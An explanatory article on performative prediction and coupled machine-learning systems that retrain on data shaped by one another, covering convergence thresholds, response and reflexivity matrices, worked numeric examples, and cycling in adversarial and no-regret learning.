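# Learning systems that retrain on data shaped by one another

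## What does it mean for learners to retrain on data they jointly shape?

Most machine learning systems change after they are first built. A bank, map service or online shop collects new data, refits its model and deploys the new version, perhaps every day, perhaps a few times a year. A system that repeats this cycle is a learner. In one retraining round, the operator deploys a model, the data change as people act on its predictions, and the operator refits the model. When several learners serve the same market or public, each also trains on responses that the others caused, and they are called coupled learners.

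Two learning systems can influence each other through nothing more than a shared price. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gives the example of two investment companies, each with a model that predicts share prices. The companies exchange no data or code, but each trades on its forecasts, the trades move prices, and those prices end up in both companies' records. An improvement or a bug in one company's model may therefore change what the other bids and buys. The engineers called this a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other indirectly, through the world. In a direct loop, by contrast, a model affects the selection of its own future training data. Direct loops are hard to analyse, but statisticians at least recognise the problem. The two companies are a thought experiment, and the engineers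 did not measure the effect.

### One learner and its own data

The mathematics starts with a single learner. In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data that the model has to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its current form in machine learning. In its plainest example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

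Their central device is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. In the bank's case, a strict lending model leads to a different population of applicants and repayments than a lax one. The bank doesn't know this map in advance and learns it one point at a time, by deploying a model and observing who applies and who repays.

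A performatively stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it helps to produce. Suppose the bank's model forecasts that 7% of a group will default, the bank sets its rates accordingly, and 7% of the group then defaults. Retraining on those records gives the same model.

The question of whether such points exist is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast would itself change the economy and so invalidate the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found an answer. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, presents it as a drawing, with the published forecast, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes, also from 0 to 1, on the vertical. If the outcome varies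 continuously with the forecast, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge and must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point the forecast comes true even though everyone has read it.

The argument breaks if the curve has a jump. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the deployed model is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A learner that starts at 0 observes 1, refits to 1, observes 0, refits to 0, and keeps alternating forever. Such jumps are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

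### When does retraining settle down?

Retraining may never reach a stable point, even if one exists. Perdomo and colleagues found a condition under which it does.

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, the sensitivity of the distribution map. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is how much probability has to move times how far. Each unit of shift changes the slope of the loss, the function that training minimises, by at most β, the loss's smoothness. The best-fitting model sits where the slope is zero, and the more sharply the loss curves, the less a given change in slope can move that point. If the curvature is at least γ, the loss's strong convexity, then the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ.

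So a one-unit difference between two deployed models turns into a difference of at most εβ/γ after retraining. If that number is below one, which is to say if

ε < γ/β,

then every round shrinks the distance to the stable point by at least that factor. Repeated retraining converges, there is exactly one stable point, and it does not matter where the learner began.

The factor also sets the pace of convergence. At 0.6, ten rounds are enough to cut the error to under a hundredth of its initial size. At 0.95, the same guarantee takes 90 rounds. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, remark that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, a learner on the safe side of the threshold can still take years to reach its stable point.

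### The same thing in numbers

Take a model that consists of a single number, say the change in cents that a firm forecasts for a share on an ordinary day. Suppose that when the firm deploys a forecast, the average change turns out to be 5 plus r times that forecast. The 5 is what would happen under a forecast of zero, and r is the pull of the forecast on the price. If the firm trains by squared error, the best new forecast is simply the average of the recent data, so each round follows the rule

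new model = 5 + r × old model.

With the loss written as half the squared error, γ and β are both 1 and ε is the size of r. The theorem then guarantees convergence whenever r lies strictly between −1 and 1. Here are four values of r, each with a first forecast of 10:

| r | Stable point | Forecasts in rounds 0 to 5 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.5 | 10, 11, 11.6, 11.96, 12.18, 12.31 | settles |
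| 1.1 | −50 | 10, 16, 22.6, 29.86, 37.85, 46.63 | runs away |
| −0.6 | 3.125 | 10, −1, 5.6, 1.64, 4.02, 2.59 | overshoots by less each round |
| −1.1 | 2.38 | 10, −6, 11.6, −7.76, 13.54, −9.89 | overshoots by more each round |

A positive r describes a self-fulfilling prediction. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently and so gets the click. A negative r describes a self-negating prediction, such as when a traffic service reports that a road is clear and drivers then fill it. At r = 1.1 there is a stable point at −50, but each retraining increases the forecast's distance from it by 10%.

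Subtracting the stable point from both sides of the rule shows that the gap between the forecast and the stable point is multiplied by r each round, which explains all four rows. A positive r keeps the forecast on the same side of the stable point, and a negative r moves it to the other side. A one-parameter linear learner can therefore oscillate only by switching sides every round, so it can't produce a slower wave, such as one that takes eight rounds to repeat. But a single learner with two or more parameters can also circle its stable point, so attributing a cycle to coupling requires first ruling out that a learner would cycle on its own.

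### How far to trust the threshold

The condition ε < γ/β guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge when the condition fails. For example, a learner might have two parameters, with each round of retraining setting the first to five times the old value of the second and the second to zero. The sensitivity is 5, far over the limit, yet after two rounds both parameters are zero and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues showed that no weaker bound on ε would keep the guarantee, because for any γ and β they could build a case with ε at or above γ/β in which retraining never converges.

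The condition on curvature matters just as much. One counterexample uses a linear loss, βyθ, with θ confined between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to ε times the deployed model. The stable point is 0, but a straight line has its minimum at an endpoint, so retraining from anywhere except 0 alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. This is a practical problem because real learning problems rarely meet global convexity conditions, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They also know of no work that recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Most experiments add an invented reaction to an ordinary dataset.

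Above the threshold, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game. Farina and Perdomo avoid this by letting the operator draw at random from several models. Mixing evenly over the models produced by any "no-regret" method (one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight) then gives a stable mixture for any distribution map. In the flipping example above, a near-stable mixture puts equal weight on 1/2 and a value just below it. The data are then equal numbers of ones and zeros, and no fixed model does noticeably better on them than 1/2 does. This is a real advance, but it is a weaker kind of stability, because only the mixture is stable and the individual models in it may differ.

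Convergence to a stable point does not mean that the model is a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data a stable model generates never contradict it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. If the coin has a natural bias of 0.2 and each unit of forecast adds 0.2 to it, retraining follows the rule "0.2 + 0.2 × old model" and settles at 0.25. The model with the lowest error after deployment is 0.33, which overstates the bias and so makes the coin easier to predict. The gap in error is small in this example. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains a case where the unique stable point has the highest loss after deployment of any model, and retraining converges to it for part of the range of ε.

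### Several learners

With several learners, the distribution map takes all the deployed models as its input, written D(θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ). A performatively stable point is then a set of models, each of which is the best fit to the data that the whole set produces. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) treats this setting as a game between learners and distinguishes performatively stable points from Nash equilibria, in which each player takes into account how its own choice will shift the data. At a performatively stable point, each learner fits its current data without considering that effect, which is closer to what firms that retrain on a schedule do.

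Usually, each learner's loss depends only on its own model and data, so the training problems within a round are independent. The learners affect one another through the data their models go on to shape. In the share example, this adds one term to the rule, so that firm A's new model is 5 + r × A's old model + s × B's old model, and likewise for B. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.1 for both, the two firms can rest together at 16.7, whereas each alone would rest at 12.5. Firm A cannot distinguish B's contribution from a fact about the market using only its own records. If A retrains and gets the same model back, that result holds only as long as B's model does not change. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a general condition for such systems to converge, which reduces to the one above when there is a single learner.

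Learners can come to share data in several ways, and the differences matter for what one would expect to observe.

In a **shared data pool**, every learner trains on the same record. Narang and colleagues give the example of competing map services. Each service recommends routes, drivers choose among them, and all the services train on the same resulting travel times. The two investment companies also share a data pool. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) has a version of this example in which several hedge funds predict one price, and each fund has an influence weight that can be read as its capital. The paper's equation gives that influence a minus sign, so a higher prediction always lowers the outcome. This fits traffic well, but it fits less well when a fund's own buying drives up the price it is predicting.

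In some systems, each learner has its own records, but the people in them respond to all the learners. Narang and colleagues give the example of universities, which receive different pools of applicants. Each applicant shapes one application with several admissions policies in mind, so every pool depends on every policy. Ride-hailing is another of their examples. Passengers compare prices across platforms, so the demand that one platform records depends on what its rivals charge. A learner in this setting may be unable to observe its rivals' data, in which case it sees only the part of the public's reaction that appears in its own.

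**Direct training on another model's outputs.** One model writes text or makes images and another trains on them, so the first can affect the second without any public reaction. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, describe this as a graph with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. In each round, a model fits its own real data plus a weighted mixture of what the models pointing at it (possibly including itself) produced the round before. A weight λ sets how much the synthetic part counts. At λ = 1 it counts as much as the real data, and at λ = 0.5 it makes up a third of the total.

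Some models already train on the output of others. Microsoft's Orca learned from large numbers of instructions and answers generated by ChatGPT and GPT-4, the small language model Phi-3 relied heavily on text from larger models, and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 trained on captions rewritten by a separate captioning model. Each of these examples shows influence in only one direction. To complete a loop, some of Orca's output, for instance, would have to enter the training data of GPT-4's successors, perhaps through the public web. The question would then be how repeated training on model-generated data affects quality, a problem known as model collapse.

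The boundaries between these positions are not sharp. When people read, rewrite and post a language model's output, the result is somewhere between a public reaction and direct training. A firm can also be in two of these positions at once.

### Reacting is not retraining

Retraining is different from reacting within fixed rules. Suppose two firms run trading programs that always sell if the price has dropped 2% in the past hour. One program sells, the price falls further, and the other program sells, perhaps within seconds. The first program has set off the second, but neither rule has changed. Retraining happens when a firm later fits a new rule, say a 3% trigger, to records that include the slide. In slides for a talk on their work, Piliouras and Yu make the same distinction. They define a learner's model as the rule that produces decisions, such as a navigation app's recommendation algorithm,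 a college's acceptance rule or a hedge fund's automatic bidder. A single route, admission or bid is one output of that rule.

In Sculley and colleagues' example, a bug in one company's model changes what another company buys. Read strictly, the example shows only a reaction, because this can happen even if the second company never updates anything. The companies become coupled learners once they refit their models to the resulting prices.

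The distribution map D(θ) describes the data after everyone has finished responding to the deployed models, but the basic framework does not specify how long that takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle into a new pattern within hours of a change in route advice, while loan applicants may need years to work out how a lending model treats them. An extended framework handles slow responses by letting the next batch of data depend on the previous batch as well as on the model. In one version, only some of the population responds each period, so the data keep drifting for many periods even if the model does not change.

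Drift is therefore poor evidence of retraining. A firm that refits before the public has finished adjusting trains on a partly adjusted population, and the movement it then observes mixes the old adjustment with the new. Some learners update after every data point, so a retraining round lasts no longer than one transaction and reacting is nearly indistinguishable from retraining. For most systems, though, the two can be told apart by checking whether any parameters changed during the episode. If two trading programs send a price into a spiral that lasts a few minutes, and both firms refit their models only overnight, then the spiral came from the rules the programs already had.

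## Can learners that are stable alone become unstable together?

Learners that are stable alone can become unstable together. For example, two firms forecast the same share, and each firm's new forecast is 5 + r × its own old forecast + s × the other firm's. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.1, both forecasts settle. With s = 0.5 and both forecasts starting at 10, the next ones are 16, 22.6, 29.86 and 37.85, and they keep rising. A single learner with r = 1.1 produces the same numbers. But if one firm stops retraining and leaves its forecast at 10, the other's settles at 25, so neither firm's feedback on itself is enough to cause the growth.

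### The response matrix

The four coefficients in the two firms' rules form the response matrix. Each row belongs to one learner and has one entry for each deployed model, giving how far, and in which direction, the learner's retrained model moves when that deployed model moves by one unit. The runaway pair's matrix is (0.6, 0.5; 0.5, 0.6), where the semicolon separates the rows. The diagonal entries, both 0.6, are the learners' responses to their own models, a kind of response that a single learner also has. The other entries are the links between the learners, meaning each one's response to the other's model.

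The constant 5 affects where the stable point lies but not whether the firms reach it. If we track each forecast's gap from the stable point, the 5 drops out, and each round of retraining multiplies the gaps by the response matrix. This assumes that the firms all retrain at once and move fully to the new best fit, since damping or a different update order would change the matrix.

In this pair, if the two gaps are equal, each round multiplies both by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If they are equal in size but opposite in sign, each round multiplies both by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. These two factors are the matrix's eigenvalues, and every starting position is a mixture of the two patterns. After a few rounds the pattern with factor 0.1 has nearly vanished, and what remains grows by 10% a round. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues.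 Every disturbance dies out if the spectral radius is below one, and almost every disturbance eventually grows if it is above one.

Some matrices rotate the gaps, so no pattern of gaps keeps its proportions from one round to the next. Their eigenvalues are complex numbers, a ± bi. Their size, √(a² + b²), is still the growth factor per round, and their angle determines what fraction of a full cycle the gaps complete each round.

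Real models have far more than one parameter, and their responses are rarely linear. With more parameters, each entry of the matrix becomes a block of numbers, but the spectral radius rule stays the same. When responses are nonlinear, the matrix is accurate only near the stable point. A spectral radius above one then means that small disturbances grow, but they may settle into a cycle of limited size.

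### Three pairs

The table shows three pairs of learners. In each pair, learner 1 starts one unit away from its stable point and learner 2 starts at its own stable point.

| Pair | Response matrix | Learner | Gap from the stable point, rounds 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.5; 0.5, 0.6) | 1 | 1, 0.60, 0.61, 0.67, 0.73, 0.81, 0.89 |
| | | 2 | 0, 0.50, 0.60, 0.67, 0.73, 0.81, 0.89 |
| B | (0.6, 0.9; −0.9, 0.6) | 1 | 1, 0.60, −0.45, −1.24, −0.96, 0.30, 1.48 |
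| | | 2 | 0, −0.90, −1.08, −0.24, 0.97, 1.45, 0.60 |
| C | (1.1, 0.5; −0.5, 0.3) | 1 | 1, 1.10, 0.96, 0.71, 0.43, 0.19, 0.02 |
| | | 2 | 0, −0.50, −0.70, −0.69, −0.56, −0.38, −0.21 |

Pair A, the two share forecasters, has eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.1. The coupling is reinforcing, so when one forecast is too high, it pulls the other up, which pulls the first up further. Learner 1's gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6 in the first round, so someone who watched only that round would conclude that the system was settling.

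Pair B has opposed coupling, in which one learner follows the other, which moves away. For example, a chain store's model might learn to stock whatever a boutique promotes, while the boutique's customers drop any style the chain takes up. The eigenvalues are 0.6 ± 0.9i, with size 1.08. The gaps turn through about 56 degrees a round, so a cycle takes about 6.4 rounds, and each cycle is about 65% larger than the last. The cycle must come from the coupling, because a lone learner with a response of 0.6 returns to its stable point from one side, without oscillating.

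In pair C, learner 1 has a response of 1.1 to its own model and would diverge on its own. Together the two learners have eigenvalues 0.7 ± 0.3i, with size 0.76, and both settle. When learner 1 rises by one unit, learner 2 falls by half a unit the next round, which pulls learner 1 down by a quarter of a unit the round after. This outweighs the 10% by which learner 1 would otherwise grow each round. If learner 2's operator stopped retraining it, perhaps as a precaution, learner 1 would diverge.

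### Links matter when they form a loop

For two learners with the same response r to themselves, the eigenvalues are r plus and minus the square root of the product of the two links, so the links affect them only through that product. A large platform might move a small rival's model by 5 units for each unit its own model moves, while the rival moves the platform's by only 0.05. The product is 0.25, as in pair A, so with the same r the two diverge as fast as pair A does.

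The sign of the links' product also matters. With r = 0.6, two links of equal size make the pair unstable once that size exceeds 0.4 if they have the same sign, or 0.8 if they have opposite signs.

Negative self-responses can instead produce growing oscillations. Suppose two ride services set fares in proportion to the demand they last recorded, and each service's demand falls with its own fare and rises with its rival's. Their matrix might be (−0.6, 0.5; 0.5, −0.6), with eigenvalues −0.1 and −1.1. Either service alone would overshoot by less each round and settle. When both retrain, one fare ends up high and the other low, the two switch every round, and the gap between them grows by 10% each time.

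If influence runs in only one direction, the product is zero and the eigenvalues are just the learners' responses to themselves. A model like Orca, which learned from GPT-4's outputs without GPT-4 learning from it, can't become unstable in the long run through that link, but a disturbance can still grow before it fades. With the matrix (0.6, 5; 0, 0.6), a one-unit disturbance to learner 2 puts learner 1 5, 6, 5.4, 4.32 and 3.24 units from its stable point in the next five rounds, and the gap doesn't fall below one unit until round nine. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated the same effect with 100 learners in a line, each influenced only by itself and those further along. The spectral radius was 0.5, but the distance from the stable point grew before it shrank. A few rounds of growth are therefore weak evidence of instability.

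Learners that train on one shared data pool and fit it in the same way have identical rows in the matrix, and after one round they all hold the same model. The matrix's only nonzero eigenvalue is then the sum of their influences. Three hedge funds that each move the price by 0.4 per unit of forecast have a spectral radius of 1.2 together, though each would have 0.4 alone. The number of funds matters less than their total influence, which can even produce chaos under some update rules. If three funds divide one fund's capital between them, their total influence may stay the same as that fund's.

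### Conditions that guarantee convergence

Operators don't know the response matrix in advance, so the theorems work from upper bounds on it, as Perdomo and colleagues did for one learner. Narang and colleagues proved a condition of this kind for several learners. For each learner i, take the ratio

ε_i β_i / γ,

where ε_i limits how far that learner's data shift when the whole set of models moves by one unit, β_i is the smoothness of its loss, and γ is a lower bound on the curvature of all the learners' training problems taken together. Square the ratios, add them up and take the square root. If the result is below one, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any start.

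This test sums over the learners, so it gets stricter as more join, even if they don't affect one another. Three such learners, each with a ratio of 0.6, have a combined score of 0.6 × √3 ≈ 1.04 and fail the test, though each converges.

Narang and colleagues also ran an experiment based on Uber and Lyft rides from 11 locations in Boston. The rides are real, but a heuristic determined how demand responded to the two firms' prices. The experiment can therefore illustrate how the methods behave under an assumed response, but not how strongly passengers couple the two real services or which side of the threshold the firms are on.

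In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) note that no firm can work out β without knowing how its data would shift. They replace ε_i β_i with a single number, the largest change in the slope of a learner's loss per unit of change in the models, and estimate it from the models that retraining actually produces. This is more practical, but they combine the numbers in the same way as before, so the three unrelated learners would still fail the test.

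Yan and Cao, in *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions*, instead describe each learner's data with influence weights that add up to one, so that ε_i measures the effect of all the learners moving together. If the learners are identical and share the influence equally, the condition is the same as for a single learner, however many there are. This matches the example of the funds that divide one fund's capital. If each learner affects only its own data, Yan and Cao need only the largest ratio to be below one, which the three unrelated learners satisfy.

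### The reflexivity matrix

Mahrous and Di Pietro's test keeps every pair of learners separate. Their reflexivity matrix has one entry for each pair,

Γ_ij = a_ij / γ_i,

where a_ij limits how much the slope of learner i's loss can change when learner j's model moves by one unit, and γ_i is the curvature of learner i's own loss. By the same reasoning as for a single learner, Γ_ij is an upper bound on the size of the corresponding entry of the response matrix, with the sign discarded. If the spectral radius of this matrix is below one, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point.

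The reflexivity test improves on the earlier condition for a ring of four learners. Suppose each learner responds only to the one before it, with learner 1 responding to learner 4, and every link is 0.6. A unit disturbance shrinks to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22 as it passes round the ring, and to 0.13 when it returns to its starting point. The spectral radius is 0.6, so the reflexivity test guarantees convergence, whereas Narang and colleagues' condition gives 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 and does not. For learners with squared-error losses and data that respond linearly, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that their test is never the stricter of the two.

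The proof compares two runs of the same system that start from different models, and tracks the distance between each learner's models in the two runs. The distances after a round are at most the reflexivity matrix times the distances before it, so after t rounds they are at most the t-th power of the matrix times the original distances. If the spectral radius is below one, those powers shrink towards zero, so the runs converge to each other whatever models they started from.

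To show that they also end up at a fixed point, the proof needs a measure of distance that shrinks in every round, and an ordinary measure may not. With the reflexivity matrix (0.5, 0.8; 0.2, 0.5), whose spectral radius is 0.9, distances of 1 and 1 can become 1.3 and 0.7. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, gives each learner a positive weight, here 2 and 1. Dividing each distance by its learner's weight and taking the larger result gives a measure that falls from 1 to 0.7 in the example and by at least 10% in every round. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a rule that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the rule leads there.

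### Stable learners still affect one another

Coupling can slow convergence considerably even when the learners remain stable together. With r = 0.6, links of 0.3 raise the spectral radius to 0.9, and cutting an error to a hundredth of its original size can take 44 rounds instead of ten.

Linking learners also magnifies changes that have nothing to do with feedback. Suppose the share's change under zero forecasts rises from 5 to 6 in firm 1's records but stays at 5 in firm 2's. Without a link, firm 1's stable forecast rises by 2.5. With links of 0.3, it rises by 5.7, and firm 2's rises by 4.3 although nothing changed in its own market. Wang, Yau and Wai's *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (2023) studies this question in larger networks, where some learners cooperate in training while their data depend on their neighbours' models. The size of each learner's shift depends partly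 on its centrality, or how well connected it is in the network. For the special case of squared error and linear responses, Mahrous and Di Pietro credit this earlier work with a necessary and sufficient spectral condition.

Training errors build up in the same way. If each refit misses the exact best fit by up to η, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of the stable point, where α is the factor by which each round shrinks the weighted distance. This bound is 2.5η at α = 0.6 and 10η at α = 0.9. Learners that meet the condition for convergence can still drift far from their stable point because each trains on a limited sample.

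### Failing the test

The reflexivity test is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because it ignores the signs of the learners' responses to one another. For linear learners with squared-error losses, the tightest reflexivity matrix is the response matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The table adds a fourth pair, pair A with one link reversed.

| Pair | Spectral radius of the response matrix | Spectral radius of the reflexivity matrix | What happens |
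|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 1.10 | runs away |
| A with one link reversed | 0.78 | 1.10 | settles |
| B | 1.08 | 1.50 | growing cycle |
| C | 0.76 | 1.34 | settles |

Pair C fails the test but still converges. Pair A and its altered version have the same reflexivity matrix, yet one diverges and the other converges, so no test based only on the sizes of the responses could distinguish them. Mahrous and Di Pietro state that failing the test does not by itself show that a pair is unstable.

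Still, any looser test would lose the guarantee. For any reflexivity matrix with a spectral radius above one, there is a linear system whose responses are all positive and equal the entries of the matrix. In that system, plain retraining moves away from the stable point from almost every start.

Mahrous and Di Pietro sought a stronger result, a limit on what any learning method could achieve above the threshold. They constructed a family of systems with spectral radius 1 + δ in which the learners know everything except one hidden sign. The sign determines which of two opposite points is stable, and the data are so noisy that learners need on the order of 1/δ rounds to identify it. Until then, they lose at least a fixed amount per round on average, whatever retraining rule they use. Pooling their observations would not prevent this loss, because even a learner who saw every signal couldn't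 identify the sign in time.

This result covers only one constructed family, and Mahrous and Di Pietro do not claim that every system above the threshold is unlearnable. With the constant from their proof, the losses last for 1/(2δ) rounds, which is 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01, five at 1.1, and less than one above 1.5. The variance of the noise also has to grow as 1/δ. The losses don't depend on the feedback. With the feedback set to zero and the noise unchanged, the learners are just as slow to identify the sign, and the same argument gives the same minimum loss. The convergence theorem assumes retraining without noise, so the two results are not directly comparable. The better evidence that feedback does harm above the threshold is that retraining diverges in cases like pair A.

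Learners above the threshold can use no-regret methods instead of plain retraining. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to several learners, showing that if every learner uses a no-regret method, the history of jointly deployed models, with equal weight on each round, is approximately stable. The remaining error is at most the average regret of the worst-performing learner. This result requires bounded losses but no limit on the strength of the feedback. Because the guarantee is for the joint history, firms that want to use the mixture afterwards would have to pick the same past round and all redeploy their models from it. If each firm picked its own round, they could deploy a combination of models that never occurred, which the guarantee would not cover.

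### Unstable compared with what?

Whether coupling adds instability "beyond a single learner" depends on which single learner serves as the baseline.

One baseline is the same learner with the others frozen, meaning that they stay in the market but stop retraining. Only the learner's response to its own model is then left. By this comparison, coupling causes the instability in pairs A and B and eliminates it in pair C. Removing the others would change more than their retraining. If a ride service shut down, its passengers would move to the remaining one, whose response to its own prices might then be quite different. Freezing is therefore the cleanest way to isolate the effect of coupling.

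Another baseline is a single owner who retrains all the models. Suppose one company buys both share forecasters and continues to fit each model to its own records with its own loss. The response matrix doesn't change, so pair A runs away as before. Treating the two models as one learner with two parameters and a summed loss wouldn't help either. While the data are held fixed, each part of the sum depends on only one parameter, so the minimum is the same as for two separate firms. By this comparison, having several firms adds nothing, and a single company with two models could also produce pair B's cycle.

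A merger does make a difference if the owner requires one common model. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, by Li, Yau and Wai, studies learners that must agree on a model while minimising the sum of their losses. If each of the three pairs had to share one model fitted to both sets of records, that model would respond to itself by 1.1 in pair A, 0.6 in pair B and 0.7 in pair C. Sharing a model ends the cycle in pair B, because there are no longer two models with one following the other. It doesn't help pair A, where the problem was that both models moved the same way.

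The last baseline is an owner who anticipates how the models will change the data and chooses all of them to minimise one total loss. Such an owner doesn't need rounds of retraining, so the models can't diverge from one round to the next. In pair A, if the forecasts do not affect the spread of the daily price changes, the most accurate choice is the stable point, where both firms forecast a change of −50 cents and cause it by trading on the forecast. The owner could stay there indefinitely by leaving the models alone, but ordinary retraining would make any small error grow by 10% a round.

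This owner needs to know far more than the others. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an operator can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produces. To check that a model is the best possible one, the operator has to compare it with every other model on the data each would produce.

Foresight also brings market power. Take two ride services, each of which sells 10 − 2p + q rides when its own fare is p and its rival's is q. If each anticipates how passengers will respond to its own fare, they reach a Nash equilibrium with both fares at 3.33. A single owner who maximises total revenue charges 5. The higher fare is unrelated to instability, so comparing the two services with this owner mixes the effects of feedback with those of rivalry. Narang and colleagues use "social optimum" for the choice that minimises the learners' total loss, but that total leaves out the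 passengers.

Learners that anticipate only the effect on their own data may end up close to where they would if they anticipated nothing. Yan and Cao proved an upper bound on the distance between the stable point and the Nash equilibrium. The bound grows with each learner's influence on its own data and is zero if no learner has any, as in the ring. In their simulations of competing producers and of a ride-hailing market, the distance grew with the strength of the feedback but remained marginal. For learners like these, anticipating their own effect instead of retraining naively changes the resting point very little, although it may determine whether they reach it.

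## Why do coupled learners cycle or turn chaotic when each follows a sensible rule?

The threshold that Mahrous and Di Pietro found applies to learners that refit their models completely in every round, like those in the last section. Many deployed systems instead use gradient descent, which keeps the old model and shifts it a little in the direction that would have reduced the error on the latest data. How far the model shifts depends on the step size, also called the learning rate.

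Smaller steps can help a lone learner settle. Suppose full retraining would multiply the learner's gap from its stable point by m. If the learner moves only a fraction s of the way to the new best fit, it multiplies the gap by 1 − s + s × m instead. With m = −1.1, full retraining overshoots by more each round, but half steps change the factor to −0.05, so the gap almost vanishes in one round. With m = 1.1, half steps only slow the gap's growth from 10% a round to 5%.

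Learners that take small, sensible steps can still cycle forever or jump around unpredictably. This happens when their aims are opposed or when their combined influence on the data is too large for their step size.

### Opposed aims

Let x be how far a gang of fraudsters leans towards phone scams (positive) or email scams (negative), and let y be how far a bank's detection model leans towards screening calls (positive) or emails (negative). The bank catches more when the two lean the same way, so suppose its extra catch, compared with no leaning, is x times y. The gang's model adjusts x to minimise this product, and the bank's model adjusts y to maximise it. The equilibrium is where x and y are both zero, because neither model can do better there by changing its own number.

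The slope of x times y is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both learners update at once with step size η, the rules are

new x = x − η × y,
new y = y + η × x.

If x = 1 and y = 0 at the start, opposed coupling makes the bank follow the gang towards phone scams, the gang retreat and then cross to email, and the bank follow it there. Squaring and adding the two rules shows that x² + y², the squared distance from equilibrium, is multiplied by exactly 1 + η² each round. With a step size η of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% a round and is 145 times larger after 1,000 rounds.

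Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.1, the pair takes about 63 rounds to circle the equilibrium once and ends up 37% farther from it than it started. With a step size of 0.01, a turn takes about 628 rounds and ends 3% farther out. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair moves in a circle and never gets closer to the equilibrium.

By contrast, a single learner that chooses both numbers to minimise one fixed function can't cycle if its step is small enough (below 2/β, where β is the function's smoothness). Each update lowers the function unless the slope is already zero, so the learner can't return to an earlier position, where the value was higher. It may still fail to settle. If it minimises x times y over both numbers, for example, one grows ever larger and the other ever more negative. A lone learner whose data shift with its own model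 isn't minimising a fixed function, which is why it can circle its stable point if it has two or more parameters.

This problem arises in generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) used the x times y game as a simplified model of that training and found that the outcome depends on the order of the updates. If the learners take turns, with the second reacting to the first one's new position, they follow a fixed ellipse around the equilibrium, neither converging nor diverging. At a step of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%.

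They also analysed extrapolation, in which the learners work out where the next step would take them both, then update using the slopes at that point. At a step of 0.1, this shrinks the distance by about 0.5% a round, so after 1,000 rounds it is 1/145 of its starting value. This is easy for one laboratory training two networks, but two rival firms would each need to know or guess the other's next step.

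The example sits on the border between settling and spiralling outwards, because neither learner would move towards zero on its own. If we add a small penalty for extreme positions, the gang minimises xy + 0.05x² and the bank maximises xy − 0.05y². With steps of 0.1, the pair's distance from zero then shrinks by 0.5% a round, and the pair settles. With steps of 0.3, it grows by 1.5% a round. Learners with opposed aims can therefore settle, but a step size that would be harmless for either learner alone can make the pair spiral outwards.

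### Learners with almost no regret

Replacing gradient descent with a better learning rule may not prevent the spiral. Learning rules are usually judged by their regret, which is how far they fall short of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, showed that learners using no-regret methods, which keep this shortfall small, can still cycle forever.

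They studied zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their example, Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. At the equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Each learner uses a rule called "follow the regularised leader", which favours the choices that have worked best so far, with a penalty that stops it from committing too heavily to one of them. Gradient descent and many other common rules are versions of it.

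When the learners adjust continuously, this rule keeps average regret after time t to at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. For Matching Pennies with the most common penalty, the constant is about 0.69, so average regret is below 0.007 after 100 units of time. Yet from almost every starting position, the learners return arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often.

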